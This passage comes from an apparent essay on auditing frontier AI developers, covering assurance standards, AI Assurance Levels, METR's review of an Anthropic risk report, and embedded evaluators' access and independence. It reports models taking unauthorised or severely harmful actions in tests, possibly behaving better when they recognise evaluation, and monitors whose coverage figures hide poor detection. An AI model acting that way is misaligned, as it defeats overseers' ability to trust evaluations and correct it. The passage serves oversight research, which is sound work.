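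Evidence may also be missing because nobody recorded it. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, asks whether the records of an agent's run are complete enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. For example, a developer may report that a monitor stopped an attack during a test. An auditor can recheck that judgement if the records include the agent's actions, its permissions and what the monitor saw, but has to accept it if they contain only the word "blocked".

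Solozobov scored records from four sources on twelve items, where 1 would mean complete evidence. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, and none of the records would have let an auditor replay a decision under different conditions, such as a stricter permission. This is a small demonstration by one researcher using existing records, so the scores don't show what is typical of AI developers. A high score means only that the evidence exists, and that evidence may show that the agent behaved badly.

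Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. The invented developer's 15% detection figure, for example, depends on a particular monitor and number of reviewers. If the developer replaced the monitor or doubled the number of reviewers, the auditor would have to repeat the seeded test.

### What no method settles

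The seven steps can show that violations occur in 0.7% of sessions rather than 0.1%, but not whether 0.7% is acceptable. That depends on how much damage a violation can do and who suffers it.

An auditor also cannot put an upper bound on kinds of fault that nobody has thought of. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the behaviour. In Anthropic's later re-creation of one of its own incidents, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so two or three runs would probably have been enough. Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because they had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. More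 runs of the existing tests would not have helped. In other research, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be so rare or so new that no test for them exists.

Auditors can look for unfamiliar faults by reading random samples of real activity, inviting outsiders to attack the system, and studying incidents at other companies. These methods make surprises less likely, but they don't provide a number comparable to the 1% from 300 seeded faults.

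Seeded faults and simulated incidents can also mislead auditors, because some models behave differently when they are tested. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the severely harmful action in the re-creation about 30% of the time, much less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being evaluated. The direction of the error is also uncertain, because Anthropic found that the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real environment, or they might have used the statement as an excuse.

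Auditors can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of how easily a test transcript can be distinguished from real use, which developers could report alongside their test scores. But a transcript that looks real by this measure may still contain something that the tested model recognises as a sign of a test. Records of real use avoid this problem unless the model suspects a test there too, but they contain few of the rare situations that worry auditors most.

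## What outside auditors are allowed to check and publish

An auditor can follow these seven steps only as far as the *mandate* allows. The mandate is the contract or law that determines which question the auditor answers, which records and people the auditor can access, and who decides what to publish. Under a narrow mandate, a skilled auditor can make no mistakes and still confirm a metric that doesn't measure safety.

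### Three kinds of engagement

Suppose a developer reports that its monitor checked 100% of its agents' actions last month, and that agents cannot act until the monitor clears them. The developer could hire an accountant for three kinds of work:

| Engagement | Who chooses the checks | What the accountant might report |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | The developer | The log contains a billion actions and a billion verdicts, so the percentage is correct |
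| Agreed-upon procedures | The developer, with the accountant's consent | We drew 200 actions from the log and found a verdict for each |
| Assurance | The accountant | In our opinion, the developer prepared the figure according to its stated criteria |

In the second kind, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. This can work well for a client who knows which steps to request. If the list included running a harmless action that bypasses the monitor, the accountant would learn whether the percentage can fall. But a developer that wants a good result has little reason to request that step. The international standard for this work, ISRS 4400, requires accountants to refuse the work if they know the steps are inappropriate for its purpose, but it does not require them to look for better ones.

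An assurance provider must gather enough evidence to support a conclusion. With *reasonable assurance*, the provider states that the figure is fairly presented. With *limited assurance*, the provider does less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest otherwise. Many readers expect more than either. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less.

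### When criteria are suitable

Before accepting an assurance engagement, an accountant must decide whether the criteria behind the figure are suitable. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. The developer's coverage figure has possible problems with all of them:

| Characteristic | What it means | Possible problem with the 100% figure |
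|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps its users make decisions | The figure is the same whether the monitor is good or useless |
| Completeness | It leaves out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | It omits agents on other platforms and the monitor's catch rate |
| Reliability | Different accountants would get reasonably consistent results | They might count "actions" differently |
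| Neutrality | It is free from bias | The developer may have picked the platform because it had full coverage |
| Understandability | Its users can understand it | Readers may take "monitored" to mean "safe" |

A developer can fix several of these problems by writing better definitions, for example by specifying what counts as an action and naming the platforms it left out, but better definitions would not make the figure relevant.

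A strict auditor would first ask who will use the figure and for what decisions. Suppose that insurers will use it to set the developer's premium. The auditor asks what the figure would be if the monitor missed nine in ten harmful actions, and finds that it would still be 100%. The figure therefore cannot help insurers tell a well-supervised company from a badly supervised one, so the auditor declines to give an opinion on it as a measure of supervision.

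The developer could still ask for an opinion on the testable claim that its design prevents unchecked actions. If the auditor refuses to give an opinion on an uninformative percentage because it is not relevant, the developer may instead make a claim that testing could disprove.

Accountants do not always apply the test this strictly. EY gave an opinion on Meta's proactive rate using Meta's own criteria, even though the rate leaves out everything Meta failed to detect. A developer whose auditor is strict can also look for a more lenient one, or ask for agreed-upon procedures instead.

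### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor of an AI developer can be. The access in each row adds to the access in the rows above.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | No evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
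| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, incident information, decision records, interviews across several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
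| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the paper projected that AAL-2 would become feasible in the first half of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

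An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the developer's description of its monitoring, because auditors at this level take company statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor could interview the engineers and learn that agents cannot act without clearance. Brundage and colleagues also expect AAL-2 auditors to be able to detect when a company selectively uses favourable tests.

But a higher assurance level makes a conclusion more certain without making it more useful. Even if the developer tried to cheat, an AAL-4 auditor could establish that the monitor had checked every action, but readers still wouldn't know whether the monitor can detect harmful ones. Brundage and colleagues address this separately by asking auditors to choose their own measures and check their construct validity. They concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for such audits exist yet.

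An audit's scope can also mislead readers, because a finding that is correct for one system may be wrong for the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. For example, an auditor may examine a well-controlled public product while the company runs a riskier model internally, or may test a monitor in June before the company makes it less sensitive in July. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

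They also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. The auditor knows that the company has the records, so the company could not stay silent and let people assume it lacks the data.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report illustrates what a limited mandate can achieve. Anthropic argued in this section that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

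Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement with an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster research, the survey questions, and details of its follow-up with respondents. METR also used material from an earlier review, including a report with five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR picked out five main claims. For each, it stated whether it agreed and, where applicable, rated the reasoning and the information provided as "sufficient" or as having "significant issue(s)" or "critical issue(s)". An issue was critical only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. METR found no critical issues and agreed with four of the claims. It was uncertain about the fifth, that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low for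 now.

The most serious problem with the survey was the answer options. The 16 employees had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which employees would have chosen whether they thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. The survey could have shown that employees considered replacement likely, but even a unanimous result could not show that they considered it very unlikely, which is what Anthropic needed.

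Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and wrote that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with those who had given the reassuring answer. If four of the 16 had misread the question, and two had rated the model too high and two too low, following up only on the worrying answers would correct the high ratings and leave the low ones. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

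METR also thought the survey's wording might have made the model look less capable. The title referred to the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" soon. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option such as "less than 1%".

The review has two versions because Anthropic planned to correct its report in response. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the updated version covers the text that METR expected after the changes. According to the original, Anthropic wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. The updated version leaves out this issue and a minor one about the word "modest", and raises the rating for information to "sufficient". METR recommends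 the original, which better shows how carefully Anthropic had reported its evidence before an outsider checked it.

METR's scale can make weak evidence look better than it is. METR did not rate the flaws in Anthropic's evidence as critical because it had other grounds for agreeing that the risk was very low. Without those grounds, it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the flaws as critical. To judge how good an indicator is, readers need METR's reasons as well as its ratings.

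Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, because the two organisations were still piloting the process. It did not use the veto or remove anything from the text. It had also allowed METR to tell the public that the review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact a review but not veto it.

### What the laws and voluntary rules require

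METR depended on Anthropic's consent, but some rules require developers to disclose information or admit outsiders.

| Rule | What the largest developers have to report | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; for each new frontier model, summaries of risk assessments and their results; regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use | No compulsory audit, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
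| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same, after amendments | No compulsory audit, but a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk, both for the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators must test such models, with some exceptions |

According to Brundage and colleagues, the two American laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers such harms.

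Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory does not need independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looks for suitable evaluators and finds none.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a one-page document with four safety measures. One is independent evaluation, but the accord does not specify how evaluators should carry it out.

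None of these four rules requires anyone to check whether a published indicator could have shown a bad result. The EU code comes closest, because it requires scientifically rigorous model evaluations, including attention to whether the results hold outside the test. An evaluator or the AI Office could use this requirement to object to a test that every model passes. But it concerns tests of models, so it would be harder to use against figures on monitoring coverage or the share of research led by AI.

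California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A developer that presented its 100% figure as proof of good supervision, knowing that the design guaranteed that figure, might break this rule. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a correctly calculated percentage would be easy to defend.

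### Who controls what evaluators publish

Since September 2026, much of the debate has been about *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work temporarily inside a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

The companies were apparently less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would also make it harder for an auditor to notice that two companies define the same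 indicator differently.

Anthropic and OpenAI each disputed part of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that past evaluators had controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

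On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
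| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

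The tiers affect how readers should interpret an absence of criticism. If Anthropic can block a report, a lack of criticism may mean that the evaluator found no problems or that Anthropic withheld approval. In the upper tiers, readers know that Anthropic cannot veto an unwelcome finding, but it can still hide the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

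OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The assessments are short, the assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

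Two of the assessments could still show that some safety metrics are uninformative. In one, Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which comes unusually close to auditing a developer's choice of metrics. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo needs to establish the claim about detectability first, because finding no attempts is reassuring only if the company could have detected them.

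Apollo has also agreed, unusually, to publish what employees tell it in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but employees are often the people who know why an indicator never changes, and OpenAI can keep their explanation out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently.

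An evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if employees fear for their jobs and hesitate to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

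An evaluator may also soften a report without being told to. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two organisations stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing and editing the report.

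In that investigation, METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. With a fixed two-day mandate, they would have had to rely on the incomplete set.

### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so it relies on donors. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A company can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it can still end the access METR needs for its work.

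Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

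Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out similar principles, including that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but a critical report could still harm a partnership that both companies want to expand.

In financial auditing, regulators and professional bodies often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the audit firm's fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues note that staying below such limits may be difficult in AI because there are few leading developers. They recommend research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit, and want progress by the end of 2026.

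### Whether auditing should wait for better evidence

METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that verification should be the priority. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too vague to clearly confirm or disprove. Companies report alignment scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence before anyone settles on standards.

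She also wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as possible, for three reasons. Competitors could copy practices that work, since they learn about each other mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could take part in setting standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

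Empty indicators are another reason to be careful about verification. An auditor looking for claims precise enough to verify will find the 100% coverage figure before a judgement such as "very low risk". That figure could not have been lower, but the auditor could spend months confirming it and give readers more confidence in it.

Brundage and colleagues argue for building an auditing system now. They point out that many industries introduced strict outside scrutiny only after disasters. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines after a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Training auditors, agreeing on secure access and finding independent funding will take time, and AI may become much more dangerous in the meantime. Developers also have a commercial interest in favourable results, so waiting for them to produce better evidence voluntarily could take too long.

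The two positions overlap considerably, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use their own measures to evaluate companies, as well as verify the companies' claims. An investigator who inserts known bad actions to measure how many a monitor catches is both auditing the company and producing the evidence Cotra wants.

The main disagreement is over how much the public should have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues think that many important details should stay confidential and that trusted auditors can examine them and publish a summary. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited time make complete openness impossible, but she does not want readers to depend on an evaluator's judgement of difficult scientific questions. Her objection is strongest where nobody knows what counts as good evidence. If experts agree on how to test a lock, readers can rely on an inspector who reports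 that it works, but experts do not agree on how to test an AI system for hidden aims.

These arguments support giving evaluators access now and being slower to issue formal opinions. Companies can give evaluators records, interviews and the right to publish before anyone has agreed on criteria, and evaluators will probably need that access to develop good criteria. A favourable opinion based on poor criteria could make a developer's existing indicators harder to challenge.
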